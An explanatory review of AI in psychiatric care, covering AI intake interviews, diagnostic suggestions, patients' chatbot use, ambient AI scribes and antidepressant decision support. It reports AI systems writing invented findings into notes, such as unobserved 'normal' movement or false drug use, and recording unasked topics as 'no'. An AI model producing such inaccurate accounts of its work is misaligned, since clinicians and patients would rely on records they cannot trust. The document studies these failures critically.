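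**Consent.** The Boston patients were told in writing that refusing would not affect their care, and then signed a form. Joan should also know who will read the conversation and whether anyone is watching as she types. This matters more in psychiatry, where some patients fear that an honest answer could lead to detention. The clinic needs to offer an ordinary interview as an alternative. The Boston study accepted only English speakers with a laptop or desktop computer, and about 7% of those enrolled still could not finish because of technical problems.

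**The AI conversation.** AMIE first asked what was wrong, then chose its questions according to the diagnoses it was considering and the information it lacked. Before offering an assessment, it summarised what the patient had said, and the patient could correct the summary. Joan could correct a wrong date or drug name, but she would probably not notice that the summary left out what happened when she was 29.

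**Escalation.** A physician watched every Boston conversation through a shared screen, with instructions to stop it if there was immediate concern about harm to the patient or others, if the AI caused serious distress, if there was a risk of clinical harm, or if the patient asked. No conversation had to be stopped. The physician stepped in to comment three times, once to correct AMIE when it said that a past operation was still to come.

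A psychiatric clinic cannot expect to run a hundred conversations without having to stop one, because the Boston staff had already screened out emergencies and a psychiatric service would regularly see patients who meet the first criterion for stopping. Assigning a physician to each conversation also saves no clinician time. A clinic could instead have software alert an on-call clinician, but it should then schedule the interviews for hours when someone is on call and record Joan's phone number and location before the first question.

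The clinician receives the transcript, a summary and a provisional list of diagnoses. AMIE showed its list to patients as well. In psychiatry it is better to send the list only to the psychiatrist, so that Joan does not learn from a screen at home that she may have bipolar disorder. The Boston supervisors also worried about anchoring, in which a doctor sticks too closely to the first diagnosis suggested. A psychiatrist can guard against this by reading the history and writing down their own diagnosis before opening the list.

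**The psychiatrist's interview.** Boston doctors said that AMIE had changed the visit from collecting information to checking it. But in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, the doctor had not had a chance to read the material beforehand. When that happens, the patient has to tell the whole story again and the AI interview saves no time. Worse, the doctor may skip a topic, assuming the AI covered it.

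In Boston, the supervisor corrected errors with the patient straight after the conversation. Some errors in a psychiatric history will emerge only when the psychiatrist talks to the patient, so the AI's summary should remain a draft until then. It helps to mark each entry as confirmed by the psychiatrist, told only to the AI, or never asked. Without these labels, an AI scribe using the summary may copy an unconfirmed answer into the clinical note as fact.

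It is not known whether all this saves time in psychiatry. The largest trial of an AI interview before a specialist visit tested a chatbot called PreA at two centres in China. The review *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* reports that, among 2,069 patients analysed, consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for those who had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who had not. Patients also found it easier to communicate with the doctor. But the trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, excluded people with psychological disorders. Saving about a minute in a four-minute consultation is also a poor guide to the time saved in a psychiatric interview, which can last hours.

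### The Google DeepMind study

The most detailed test of an AI interviewer built for psychiatry appeared in October 2026. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts and makes the model more likely to repeat those that scored well. Most of the team works at Google, and all the models used in the training belong to Google's Gemini family.

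For the training, one language model wrote 48,243 psychiatric cases, which clinicians did not review individually. A second model played the patient and tracked the patient's hidden mood and openness, which changed with the interviewer's behaviour. A blunt question could make the patient deny a problem that a gentler approach would have brought out. The interviewer held several conversations with the same simulated patient. The model that had written the cases also scored these conversations, and the training made the interviewer more likely to respond as it had in those that scored above the group's average.

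In simplified form, the score for each conversation was

*R* = 3*C* − *P*₁ − *P*₂ − *E*

where *C* is a clinical score from 0 to 1 for history-taking, diagnosis, communication and treatment planning. *P*₁ is the largest penalty the interviewer earned in a group of errors that includes unsafe treatment (3 points) and made-up facts (2). *P*₂ is the largest in a group that includes missing a warning sign of acute harm (2), missing a critical question (1.5) and under-triage (1.5), which means treating a case as less urgent than it is. *E* covers technical errors and interviews that run past 30 turns. Since only the largest penalty in each group counts, an interviewer that has missed a warning sign loses no further points from *P*₂ by skipping a critical question too.

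The researchers then compared the trained model with the same model before training. Both had the same instructions to take a structured history and screen for danger. Thirty-two board-certified psychiatrists played the patients in 60 scenarios. Each psychiatrist played a given patient twice by text chat, once with each version, at least two days apart and without knowing which was which. Fifteen other psychiatrists, also blinded, scored the 120 transcripts.

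The trained model received the higher score in 46 of the 60 pairs (76.7%). It improved most at taking the history, particularly past medical problems and physical symptoms. The researchers also ran two larger tests with simulated patients and a language model as the judge. One used 127 cases that psychiatrists had checked, and the other used 256 cases designed to provoke unsafe behaviour.

| Result | Before training | After training | Scored by |
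|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical skills, out of 5 | 2.32 | 3.04 | Psychiatrists |
| List of diagnoses rated appropriate | 33.3% | 68.3% | Psychiatrists |
| Treatment advice comprehensive and appropriate | 26.7% | 46.7% | Psychiatrists |
| At least one inappropriate treatment advised | 20.0% | 11.7% | Psychiatrists |
| At least one critical question missed, 127 cases | 96.9% | 60.6% | Language model |
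| Warning sign of acute harm missed, 256 provocative cases | 10.9% | 6.2% | Language model |
| Under-triage, 256 provocative cases | 30.5% | 12.9% | Language model |

All these differences except the one for inappropriate treatment were statistically significant. They show that the training improved the model over the untrained base model, but no clinician interviewed the same patients, so nobody knows how a psychiatrist would have scored. The clinical skills score of 3.04 is just above the point labelled satisfactory, and the advice on treatment was inadequate in more than half of the encounters.

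The base model was also a weak baseline. It was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model that the researchers chose partly to keep the training affordable, and its interviews with the psychiatrists took a median of only 8 turns, compared with 60 for the trained model. Eight turns are too few for a psychiatric history, so part of the improvement may simply come from longer interviews. However, the pairs with the biggest difference in length did not show significantly bigger gains in score (a correlation of 0.18), which is some evidence against this explanation. Larger models might do better than either version.

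An interview of 60 turns is a lot to ask of someone who is depressed and sleeping badly, and the longest ran to 165. With simulated patients, the trained model needed a median of 16 turns. The simulated patients may have given information more readily than the psychiatrists did, but the two settings also used different software, and the study did not separate these effects.

The judge was a language model from the same family as the one used for scoring during training. It chose the trained version in 55 of the 60 pairs that the psychiatrists also scored, while the psychiatrists chose it in 46. On simulated interviews, the judge's scores barely predicted which scenarios the psychiatrists thought had improved (a correlation of 0.09). The simulations are therefore useful for comparing versions of a model but not for estimating how often it would fail in a clinic. The 12.9% under-triage rate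 also comes from cases designed to cause failure, many with a crisis hidden behind a harmless-sounding complaint. The rate in a clinic could be much lower, or higher if real patients conceal things in ways the simulation did not include.

### Questions that nobody asked

The 60.6% failure rate makes the AI's coverage sound worse than it is, because a single missed topic counted as a failure. Each of the 127 cases had a checklist of 7 to 12 items. Suppose a checklist has ten topics and the AI covers each with the same probability *q*, independently of the others. It then covers all ten with probability *q*¹⁰, which equals 39.4%, the share of interviews with nothing missing, when *q* is about 0.91. So an interviewer that covers 91% of the important topics would still miss something in about six interviews out of ten. Some missed topics will not matter to the diagnosis, but Joan's psychiatrist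 cannot tell from the summary whether past mania was one of the topics missed.

Training reduced false statements much more than omissions. The share of the 127 interviews penalised for unsupported or made-up statements fell from 46.5% to 3.1%. Schmidgall and colleagues point out that omissions are also harder to catch afterwards. If an AI recommends a drug that is dangerous for the patient, a filter or a careful reader can find the recommendation in the text. If the AI never asks a question, there is no text to filter, and a summary in which every sentence is accurate may still lead to the wrong diagnosis.

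An unasked question can also be recorded as a false "no". PhippsBot's developers and other researchers at Johns Hopkins examined this in a small pilot (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake*). They compared text interviews with simulated patients, six conducted by clinicians and ten by GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. GPT-4o then filled in a form about the patient from each transcript.

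GPT-4o's interviews brought out 88.0% of the background facts that applied to the patient, such as living alone or using cannabis, compared with 38.9% for the clinicians. But they also led to more answers on topics that nobody had raised (56.8% against 27.8% on the study's measure). All of these answers were "no", and nearly all were correct because each problem is absent in most patients. Their accuracy makes them more dangerous in practice, since a psychiatrist who checks a few and finds them correct may stop checking.

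In one interview, GPT-4o asked about thoughts of self-harm. The simulated patient answered "not really", then said they sometimes got tired of everything but nothing would come of it. GPT-4o moved on to concentration. A clinician who got a similar answer from the same patient stayed on the subject for six turns, asking about hopelessness and finally about means of suicide, and repeating the question when the patient found it hard to explain. In six of its ten interviews, GPT-4o changed the subject after a disclosure without acknowledging it.

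GPT-4o identified the safety concern in nine of ten interviews, and the clinicians did so in three of six. GPT-4o then obtained useful detail in three of its nine cases and the clinicians in two of their three. Shi and colleagues stress this second comparison, but it excludes interviews where the concern was missed. Across all interviews, GPT-4o obtained useful detail in three of ten and the clinicians in two of six, which is nearly the same rate. The clinicians had only 20 minutes and an unfamiliar chat window, so the pilot probably understates how well they do in an ordinary intake. With so few interviews, the individual mistakes are more informative than the percentages.

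Software can prevent some omissions. Schmidgall and colleagues suggest a checklist that keeps the interview open until the AI has covered the required topics, and a second system that checks for warning signs nobody has followed up. The checklist would not have helped in the exchange about self-harm, because GPT-4o asked the required question but failed to react to the answer. The psychiatrist therefore has to go back over certain topics in person, even if the summary looks complete.

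| What the psychiatrist asks or checks again | Why the AI interview is not enough |
|---|---|
| Thoughts of suicide or self-harm, following up any vague answer | The AI may ask the question and then ignore the reply |
| Every important "no" without a matching question in the transcript | The AI may have guessed |
| Past weeks of high energy and little sleep, with concrete examples; a relative's account if the patient agrees | Patients may remember mania as a good time |
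| Alcohol and drugs | Patients may play down their use when first asked |
| Earlier treatment: dose, duration, effect and reason for stopping | Patients may not realise that a past failure matters |
| Physical illness and all current medicines | A physical condition can imitate a mental one, as when an overactive thyroid looks like anxiety |
| Answers that contradict each other | The patient may have misunderstood a question |
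| Movement, facial expression, speech and signs of intoxication or withdrawal | A text conversation contains none of these |

The last check affects the diagnosis directly. A patient with schizophrenia may speak little and show little emotion, and so may a patient slowed down by severe depression. The two can look alike in a typed conversation.

Repeating these questions uses up some of the time the AI interview saves. The remaining saving comes from routine background, such as work, family and housing, which GPT-4o covered far more thoroughly than the clinicians did. This arrangement seems reasonable, provided the psychiatrist knows which parts of the report to rely on.

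### From the history to a diagnosis

Language models given a complete history tend to propose too many diagnoses. In *Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance for psychiatric reasoning*, Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026) tested three models on written cases from a teaching book that accompanies the DSM, the American diagnostic manual. When asked directly, the best model, GPT-4o, found 76.7% of the correct diagnoses (its sensitivity), but only 40.4% of the diagnoses it proposed were correct (its positive predictive value).

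The researchers then had the models use decision trees adapted from a DSM handbook. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question or rules out a diagnosis. For example, a tree for low mood might require a question about past mania before a diagnosis of depression. With the trees, GPT-4o's positive predictive value rose from 40.4% to 65.3%, while its sensitivity fell slightly, to 70.9%. The preprint had given the starting positive predictive value as 43.3%.

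If the two averages applied to a whole group of patients with 100 true diagnoses between them, GPT-4o without the trees would find about 77 of the 100 and add 113 false ones. With the trees it would find 71 and add 38, so the clinic would get six fewer correct suggestions and 75 fewer wrong ones. This is a clear improvement for a list that a psychiatrist is going to check, because a long list of doubtful suggestions takes time to work through and hides the good ones. It would be less of an improvement if one of the six lost diagnoses were Joan's bipolar disorder.

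Decision trees also depend on the interview. If the AI never asked Joan about mania and the tree treats the missing answer as a "no", it will lead to a diagnosis of depression even though each step is logical. A tree for clinical use needs a third branch for questions nobody has asked, and this branch should send them back to the psychiatrist.

Newer models overdiagnose less. A follow-up study, *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* (Sarma, 2026), tested four models from OpenAI and Google on 106 cases from the same book. Two were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Sarma also had the models check their proposed diagnoses in pairs, to decide whether the patient needed both or whether one explained the other. Using a reasoning model and adding this check each raised positive predictive value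 without a significant loss of sensitivity. The best combination, OpenAI's o3-pro with the check, reached 78% on both measures, and more capable models are now available. One case described a person with no disorder, and every model gave that person at least one diagnosis.

That single case matters because teaching cases differ from a clinic's patients. Nearly all the people in them have a disorder, and the text usually contains the facts needed to recognise it. Positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, falls when a disorder is less common. Suppose an AI recognises 80% of patients with bipolar disorder and wrongly suggests it for 5% of everyone else. If half of the patients have the disorder, 94% of those suggestions are right, but with the same error rates only 46% are right if one patient in twenty has it.

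A Swedish study tested AI interviewing and diagnosis together on real people. Lund University's *AI assisted interviews increase accuracy diagnosing mental illness* describes how an AI assistant called Alba asked 303 people 15 to 20 open questions online and then suggested diagnoses. Some participants had one of nine conditions, including depression and bipolar disorder, and others were healthy controls. Alba's suggestions matched the participants' diagnoses more closely than standard rating scales did. This result is a good argument for replacing some questionnaires with a conversation.

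*Generative AI-assisted clinical interviewing of mental health* does not show that Alba can diagnose a new patient. According to its abstract, participants reported diagnoses that clinicians had already given them. People with a diagnosis have usually learned to describe their illness in the terms that led to it. Joan has not learned those terms, so she would not understand a question about her "episodes".

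### Asking about the patient's own chatbot

Many patients will have discussed their symptoms with an AI before the clinic uses its own AI to take their history. A study described in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) found that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have used it for help with their mental health. The figure was almost half among users in severe distress, who are also the most likely to be referred to a psychiatrist.

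In April 2026 the American Psychological Association, which is separate from the American Psychiatric Association, surveyed 1,242 licensed psychologists in the United States. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* reports that 77% said their patients use AI. The psychologists' association's press release, *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*, reports that 39% had spoken with patients who used AI to diagnose themselves, and 35% had patients who treated it as an additional mental health professional.

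Among the surveyed psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 68% had noticed that patients felt supported or validated, and 41% said that patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy ways of coping. But 36% reported that patients were becoming dependent on a chatbot, and 15% that patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions. A psychologist needed only one such patient to be counted, so these figures don't show what share of patients were affected. Only 6.3% of the psychologists invited completed the survey, and those with a worrying case may have been more likely to reply. The survey also can't show whether chatbots caused the delusions or whether people who were becoming ill talked to them more.

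Chatbot use can also distort the history. The review *The Parallel Consultation* describes patients who arrive with a finished diagnosis or a request for a particular drug, such as lithium. Others may not mention the chatbot. Suppose Joan told one that she was low and could not sleep, and it suggested depression. She might then describe her illness to the clinic in the vocabulary of depression, and the clinic's AI would receive what looked like a textbook case. The two systems would appear to confirm each other, although both had worked from the same incomplete story. The psychiatrist could pick up the same mistake from Joan, which would undo any complementarity between psychiatrist and AI.

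For this reason, the psychiatrist should let Joan describe the problem in her own words first and then ask whether she has talked to a chatbot about it. If she has, it helps to know what she typed as well as what the chatbot replied, since she may have told it something she has not told anyone else. She may also have changed a dose or stopped a drug on its advice.

*The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* (Hudon, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) divides a longer conversation into five parts: which AI the patient uses and how much, why they use it, how attached they are to it, whether it has affected their beliefs or safety, and how it has affected their daily life and treatment. The framework is a guide for interviewing, and nobody has validated it as a screening test. Hudon and colleagues would adjust the depth of the questions to the patient, which is sensible when time is short.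 The psychiatrist can then skip further questions for someone who uses a chatbot to summarise lecture notes and keep them for a patient who spends hours a day seeking reassurance from one.

The opening question about chatbot use takes a few seconds, and an AI interviewer can ask it along with those about alcohol and sleep. The psychiatrist should ask it again in person. A patient who has come to rely on a chatbot may be reluctant to admit this to an AI interviewer, or may find it easier than telling a doctor. No study has yet compared how readily patients disclose it to each.

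## Writing the clinical note

About a fifth of the psychiatrists in the American survey use AI for their notes. An AI scribe lets them look at the patient instead of a keyboard, but its draft may contain things that never happened or leave out something important.

### From consent to deletion

The psychiatrist first asks Joan for permission to record. This step is easy to skip. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) reports on focus groups held after simulated consultations in Dubai, in which only two of the eight psychiatrists said they had asked. Mental health clinicians at Kaiser Permanente, a large US health provider, must ask. But in The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026), several said Kaiser had not told them where it keeps the recordings,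 for how long or who has access. Kaiser says it introduced the scribe after careful review and testing. One of the critics sits on a union bargaining committee, but Joan could reasonably ask the same questions.

The patient should also know what the AI scribe will write. Roth and Ayers (2026), in *AI scribe functions in psychiatric practice*, point out that a patient who agrees to be recorded may not realise that the scribe can also draft observations and a diagnosis. They cite a survey of 103 patients in which 63% were comfortable with AI for routine notes but only 30% with AI support for diagnosis. In acute psychosis or mania, a patient's capacity to consent can change within one appointment, so the psychiatrist may have to pause the recording and ask again.

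*AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews* (Gülegen, Haaf and colleagues, 2026) describes the automatic steps of an AI scribe tested at the Charité hospital in Berlin. A phone records the conversation, speech recognition turns it into text, and the software replaces details that identify the patient. A language model then summarises the transcript in segments of about five minutes, joins the summaries and fills in a template. An early mistake can pass through all the later steps. One patient said that her relationship had ended five or six months ago, but the transcript had "years" instead of "months". The draft note repeated the error and so lost the connection between the breakup and the start of her depression.

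The psychiatrist then corrects the draft. Roth and Ayers advise clinicians to write down their own observations and impression before they open the draft, as with an AI's list of diagnoses. Nobody has tested this advice with AI scribes in psychiatry, but following it takes little time.

Signing turns the draft into the official record. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) recommends that AI scribes require users to confirm they have reviewed each note, but a user can click a confirmation box without reading the note. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* describes a pilot at an Australian hospital service in which clinicians accepted 58% of drafts unchanged. The drafts may have been good, or the clinicians may not have read them closely.

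The clinic also has to decide when to delete the audio. Keeping it increases the privacy risk, but it is the best evidence if someone disputes the note. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a patient who found a false claim of drug use in a medical letter. Without a recording, such a patient has only her word against a signed document. A reasonable compromise is to delete the audio once the psychiatrist has signed the note and the patient has had a couple of weeks to read it.

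### What a recording leaves out

Much of a psychiatric note reorganises what the patient said, and the psychiatrist can check that part against the recording. The mental status examination, a structured description of the patient's appearance, behaviour, speech, mood and thinking during the interview, is harder for an AI scribe to draft. A surgeon may say "abdomen soft" aloud while examining someone, but a psychiatrist does not usually tell patients that they look unkempt. Most scribes work from the transcribed words, so they miss a flat or trembling voice, eye contact, restlessness and the smell of alcohol.

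The template still has lines for these findings, and the software may fill them with guesses. One of the Dubai psychiatrists saw a patient's affect wrongly recorded as "euphoric". In Berlin, a draft listed hallucinations that the doctor had not found. It also recorded "suicidality is present" for a simulated patient who had passive wishes to be dead but no suicidal thoughts or plans. That difference can determine whether a patient goes home.

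Another Dubai psychiatrist began to describe behaviour aloud, telling a patient "I can see that you're fidgeting", so that the microphone would pick it up. This might suit some patients but would probably alarm one who already feels watched. A camera could help a scribe record some facts. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe recorded simulated medication histories with 98% accuracy from video and 81% from sound alone. But judging someone's affect is much harder than reading a medicine label. Roth and Ayers add that even a good guess from video would appear in a section that readers assume contains the doctor's own observations. They want scribes to label which statements they transcribed and which they inferred.

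A topic that nobody raised can still matter to the note. "Denies suicidal ideation" implies that the clinician asked and the patient said no, while "does not endorse suicidal ideation" leaves open whether anyone asked. If the subject never came up, an AI scribe will probably leave it out, even if the psychiatrist had considered the risk, so the psychiatrist has to notice the omission.

Some disclosures need more care than the automatic draft gives them. When a patient discloses suicidal thoughts, the psychiatrist should personally record what they asked, what the patient answered, and any plan or access to means. A full account of abuse, trauma or a criminal matter may be more than other staff need. US patients can read their notes online almost immediately, and so could a relative who knows the password. The psychiatrist can offer to pause the recording and then write a short entry by hand,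 and can do the same for facts about other people, such as a husband's drinking.

### A draft note for Joan

Suppose the psychiatrist asks Joan whether she has ever needed much less sleep than usual. She says that at 29 she slept three hours a night for several weeks, planned a chain of shops and spent her savings, and that it was a wonderful time. During the interview she hardly moves. The scribe drafts this:

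> Low mood and poor sleep for two months. One antidepressant without benefit. Asked about suicidal thoughts; reports none. Psychomotor activity normal. Impression: depressive episode. Plan: try a different antidepressant.

Nothing in the audio showed how Joan moved, so the scribe invented its finding of normal psychomotor activity (the speed and amount of movement). It also left out the weeks when she was 29, perhaps because she described them as a happy memory rather than a complaint.

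| | Invented finding | Missing finding |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | "Psychomotor activity normal" | Nothing about age 29 |
| Why rereading the draft may not help | The phrase is routine and fits the plan | There is no sentence to question |
| What the transcript contains | Nothing about movement, so the finding has no support | Joan's full answer |
| What catches the error | The psychiatrist's own observation, written before opening the draft: "markedly slowed" | A required line for past mania, which the draft leaves blank although the psychiatrist remembers asking |
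| Correction | "Movement markedly slowed" | "At 29, several weeks of little sleep, grand plans and overspending; possible mania" |

Much like the required line, the template in the Dubai study marked topics as "not done" if nobody had discussed them. The psychiatrists found this useful.

The psychiatrist has to correct the two lines and also change the impression and the plan, since Joan may have bipolar disorder. Roth and Ayers warn that an invented observation and a plan can support each other, making the whole note look convincing.

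### Errors, time and burnout

Errors like Joan's are common. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations, mostly from general medicine, through three commercial scribes. They used a language model to find possible errors, then used the same model and one from another company to try to refute each one. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% contained at least one error that survived this check. Excluding invented identities and dates, which access to the patient's record might have prevented, the figure was 24.8%. Two of the scribes included physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls.

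The error rate depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. Fox and colleagues found errors in 28% to 97% of the same sample of notes, depending on the standard. A clinic comparing two products therefore has to put both through the same test. Doctors' own notes also contain errors. In one manufacturer's study that Fox and colleagues cite, reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes on the same visits.

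AI scribes seem to be weak on mental health content. In tests with simulated consultations in Ontario, 17 of 20 scribes missed important details about patients' mental health and 12 recorded the wrong drug (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026). These tests took place before the province recommended the products in 2024, so current versions may do better. In the Berlin study, AI reports agreed with the recordings on 78% of items, while doctors' reports agreed on 94%. The AI left out an average of 33.5 items per interview, compared with 6.3 for the doctors. It did well on family history and badly on mental status, although in one interview it was right that a patient had forgotten a word in a memory test, and the doctor was wrong. The study covered only six simulated interviews, the scribe used GPT-4, which is now an old model, and the company developing the scribe took part in the study.

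AI scribes save some time. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to one of two scribes or to usual care. One scribe reduced note-writing time by 9.5% relative to usual care, while the other made no significant difference. Physicians used the scribes in only about 30% of visits, which limits how much time they could save. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, observers measured 43 seconds less documentation time per consultation but no change in consultation length.

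A London study found a larger saving in mental health care. In *Multi-Site Implementation of AI Ambient Voice Technology in Mental Health*, Stanton, Wong and colleagues (2026) followed 37 clinicians through 1,085 appointments at two child mental health clinics and a child development clinic. Administrative time was 28% lower with the scribe, but the clinicians timed themselves, and the study compared periods before and after the change without randomisation. Only 60% were satisfied with the accuracy of the scribe's notes, compared with 93% for notes they had written themselves. The clinicians also did not feel that they completed administrative work more efficiently, perhaps because checking drafts they did not trust felt like work too.

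Burnout also seems to fall, though probably by less than the best-known figure. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% in 30 days, but the study had no control group. The trial with 238 physicians found modest improvements in burnout and task load. Consultant360 reports that another randomised trial found less exhaustion but no significant gain in professional fulfilment. The review *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* describes the evidence as limited, partly because two products dominate it. Any relief also depends on how employers use the time saved. In The Markup's article, a Kaiser social worker says managers often recommend the scribe to staff who fall behind with their notes under heavy caseloads.

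### More symptoms in the note, fewer depression codes

An AI scribe could also change the care a patient receives. Castro, McCoy and colleagues (2026), in *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use*, looked for such an effect in 20,302 annual check-ups at two academic health systems in eastern Massachusetts. They took 5,076 visits with an AI scribe from February 2024 to February 2025 and matched them by age, sex, race and earlier depression diagnosis to three equally large groups: visits with a human scribe, visits without a scribe in the same period, and visits from the year before. PHQ-9 scores averaged 1.2 in every group, so most patients had few symptoms of depression. GPT-4o rated the symptoms in each note from 0 to 10 in six areas, including negative emotions such as fear and sadness.

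| | AI scribe | Human scribe | No scribe, same period | No scribe, year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average note length, characters | 13,629 | 16,252 | 7,932 | 7,489 |
| Negative emotion score | 2.05 | 1.79 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| Depression code at the visit | 447 (9%) | 587 (12%) | 604 (12%) | 535 (11%) |
| Antidepressant prescribed | 275 (5%) | 313 (6%) | 317 (6%) | 319 (6%) |
| Mental health referral | 151 (3%) | 133 (3%) | 150 (3%) | 113 (2%) |
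| Any of these three | 708 (14%) | 843 (17%) | 855 (17%) | 805 (16%) |
| Depression code in the previous two years | 17% | 20% | 20% | 19% |

Symptom scores were highest with the AI scribe in all six areas. But after adjustment for differences between patients, visits with the AI scribe had 17% lower odds of a depression code, antidepressant or referral than visits without a scribe in the same period (odds ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.95). Visits with a human scribe did not differ significantly from visits without a scribe (odds ratio 0.97).

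Most of the gap is in the diagnosis codes that doctors enter for the visit. Neither prescriptions overall nor referrals differed significantly, so the evidence is too weak to say that patients received less treatment.

Differences between the patients also explain part of the raw gap. Despite the matching, the AI group had 129 fewer people with a recent depression code than the group without a scribe in the same period. People with such a code had about 21 times the odds of the combined outcome. With the counts in the table, this implies that roughly 60% of them had the outcome, compared with 6% of the others. The imbalance alone would produce about 70 fewer outcomes (129 × 0.54), nearly half of the difference of 147. The adjusted odds ratio corrects for this and leaves a gap of about 80 visits in 5,076, or 1.6 per hundred.

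Castro and colleagues suggest that automation may make clinicians less active, much as autopilot can erode pilots' skills. Other explanations also fit the data.

| Explanation | Evidence so far | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians respond less when software writes the note | No similar gap with human scribes | Randomly assign visits to a scribe or none, and compare the response to high PHQ-9 scores |
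| Clinicians who adopted the scribe already diagnosed less depression | The study had no data on individual clinicians | Compare each clinician before and after adoption, alongside colleagues who have not adopted it |
| Patients with depression refuse recording more often | The study identified AI visits by recorded consent, and this group had fewer recent depression codes | Count refusals and keep those patients in the comparison |
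| Care is the same but clinicians enter fewer codes | Prescriptions and referrals did not differ significantly | Review recordings and follow treatment for several months |
| Scribes write down more passing remarks, so notes contain more symptoms | PHQ-9 scores were the same in all groups | Have clinicians rate the conversations and the notes separately |

The last explanation concerns only the higher symptom scores. Note length alone cannot account for these scores, because human scribes wrote longer notes that scored lower. The higher scores may also depend on the product or setting, since *Ambient scribe in general practice* found that fewer symptoms were recorded with an ambient scribe.

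The missing codes seem at least as likely to reflect a change in coding habits as less attentive care. The comparison with human scribes can't show which explanation is right, because the clinicians who used human scribes may have been different from those who used AI. Fewer codes could even be an improvement if some of the missing ones were old diagnoses that doctors had carried forward. Following patients' symptoms would show whether anyone was harmed. Castro and colleagues doubt that randomised trials will be feasible now that scribes have spread so fast. But the trial with 238 physicians took place in the same period, and a similar one could measure diagnoses and treatments as well as time.

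A $150,000 project at Johns Hopkins will study how AI transcription affects the recording of mental symptoms and social circumstances in other settings where clinicians have used it for more than a year, Johns Hopkins Medicine reports. These include emergency rooms and primary care, psychiatric, and gynaecology and obstetrics clinics. Roy Adams, a researcher on the project who works in both psychiatry and computer science, says hospitals introduce these tools on the assumption that they either improve care or leave it unchanged, "but we just don't have an evidence base for that". Including psychiatric clinics could show whether scribes also change the notes when the patient's mental state is the main subject of the visit.

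## Choosing a medication with decision support

Only about a third of patients with depression reach remission on the first drug they try. Each attempt takes six to eight weeks, and doctors cannot tell beforehand which drug will suit which patient. Randomised trials have tested two decision-support systems that aim to improve this choice. Aifred, made by a company in Montreal, estimates the chance of remission on each of ten treatments. PETRUSHKA, from the University of Oxford, also takes account of the side effects patients most want to avoid.

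Neither system is meant for Joan, because both are designed for patients without bipolar disorder. If her psychiatrist had signed the AI scribe's draft, which left out the weeks when she was 29, either system would have ranked antidepressants for her. Clinicians can easily miss bipolar disorder. The trial of Aifred recruited patients whose clinicians were treating them for depression, and screening found bipolar disorder in 7 of the 89 people assessed.

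### How Aifred produces its list

Aifred combines two tools on one screen. The first applies fixed rules from the 2016 Canadian guidelines for depression. At each visit, it shows the options that fit the patient's current treatment, PHQ-9 score and progress since the last visit, along with standard doses.

The second is a neural network, a prediction model that passes data through several layers of weighted sums. Benrimoh, Armstrong and colleagues trained it on data from 9,042 patients in past antidepressant studies (*Development and Validation of a Deep-Learning Model for Differential Treatment Benefit Prediction*, 2024). Its inputs are the treatment and 25 facts that patients and clinicians enter in short questionnaires, including age, sex, ethnicity and symptoms such as insomnia, guilt and suicidal thoughts. To make the list, the software runs the same patient's answers through the network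 ten times, changing only the treatment. Eight of the treatments are single drugs and two are combinations.

The clinician then sees the treatments ranked by their estimated chance of remission. For comparison, the screen shows the patient's average estimated chance across all ten treatments and the 43% remission rate of the patients in the original data. A short report lists the five answers that most affected each estimate.

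The network had a modest AUC of 0.65 on 875 patients whose data the developers had not used in training. This means it ranked a patient who reached remission above one who did not 65% of the time. When the developers counted any probability of at least 50% as a prediction of remission, the network was right for 60% of patients, compared with 57% for predicting "no remission" for everyone. The probabilities were fairly accurate for groups, differing from the observed remission rates by about three percentage points on average.

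An AUC also measures how well a model distinguishes patients who recover from those who don't, whereas a prescriber has to choose between drugs for one patient. A network that had learned only that people with certain symptoms recover less often could reach a respectable AUC and still be useless for choosing between sertraline and venlafaxine.

The evidence that Aifred can make this second comparison is weaker. Patients who happened to receive the treatment it ranked first had a remission rate of 55%, compared with 43% overall. But the developers had built and tuned the network on these same patients. The network also ranked escitalopram first most often, and escitalopram had the highest remission rate in the data. Benrimoh and colleagues acknowledge that the drug accounts for much of the predicted improvement. Giving everyone escitalopram might have achieved much of the same gain without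 AI.

### The AID-ME trial

In *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)*, Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues (2025) tested the whole Aifred system in clinics. They randomly assigned 47 clinicians at nine Canadian and US sites, 25 to use Aifred and 22 to a control group. Patients in both groups filled in questionnaires online, and all the clinicians saw the results and were trained in the guidelines. Only the clinicians in the Aifred group had the guideline algorithm and the network's predictions, and they did not have to follow either.

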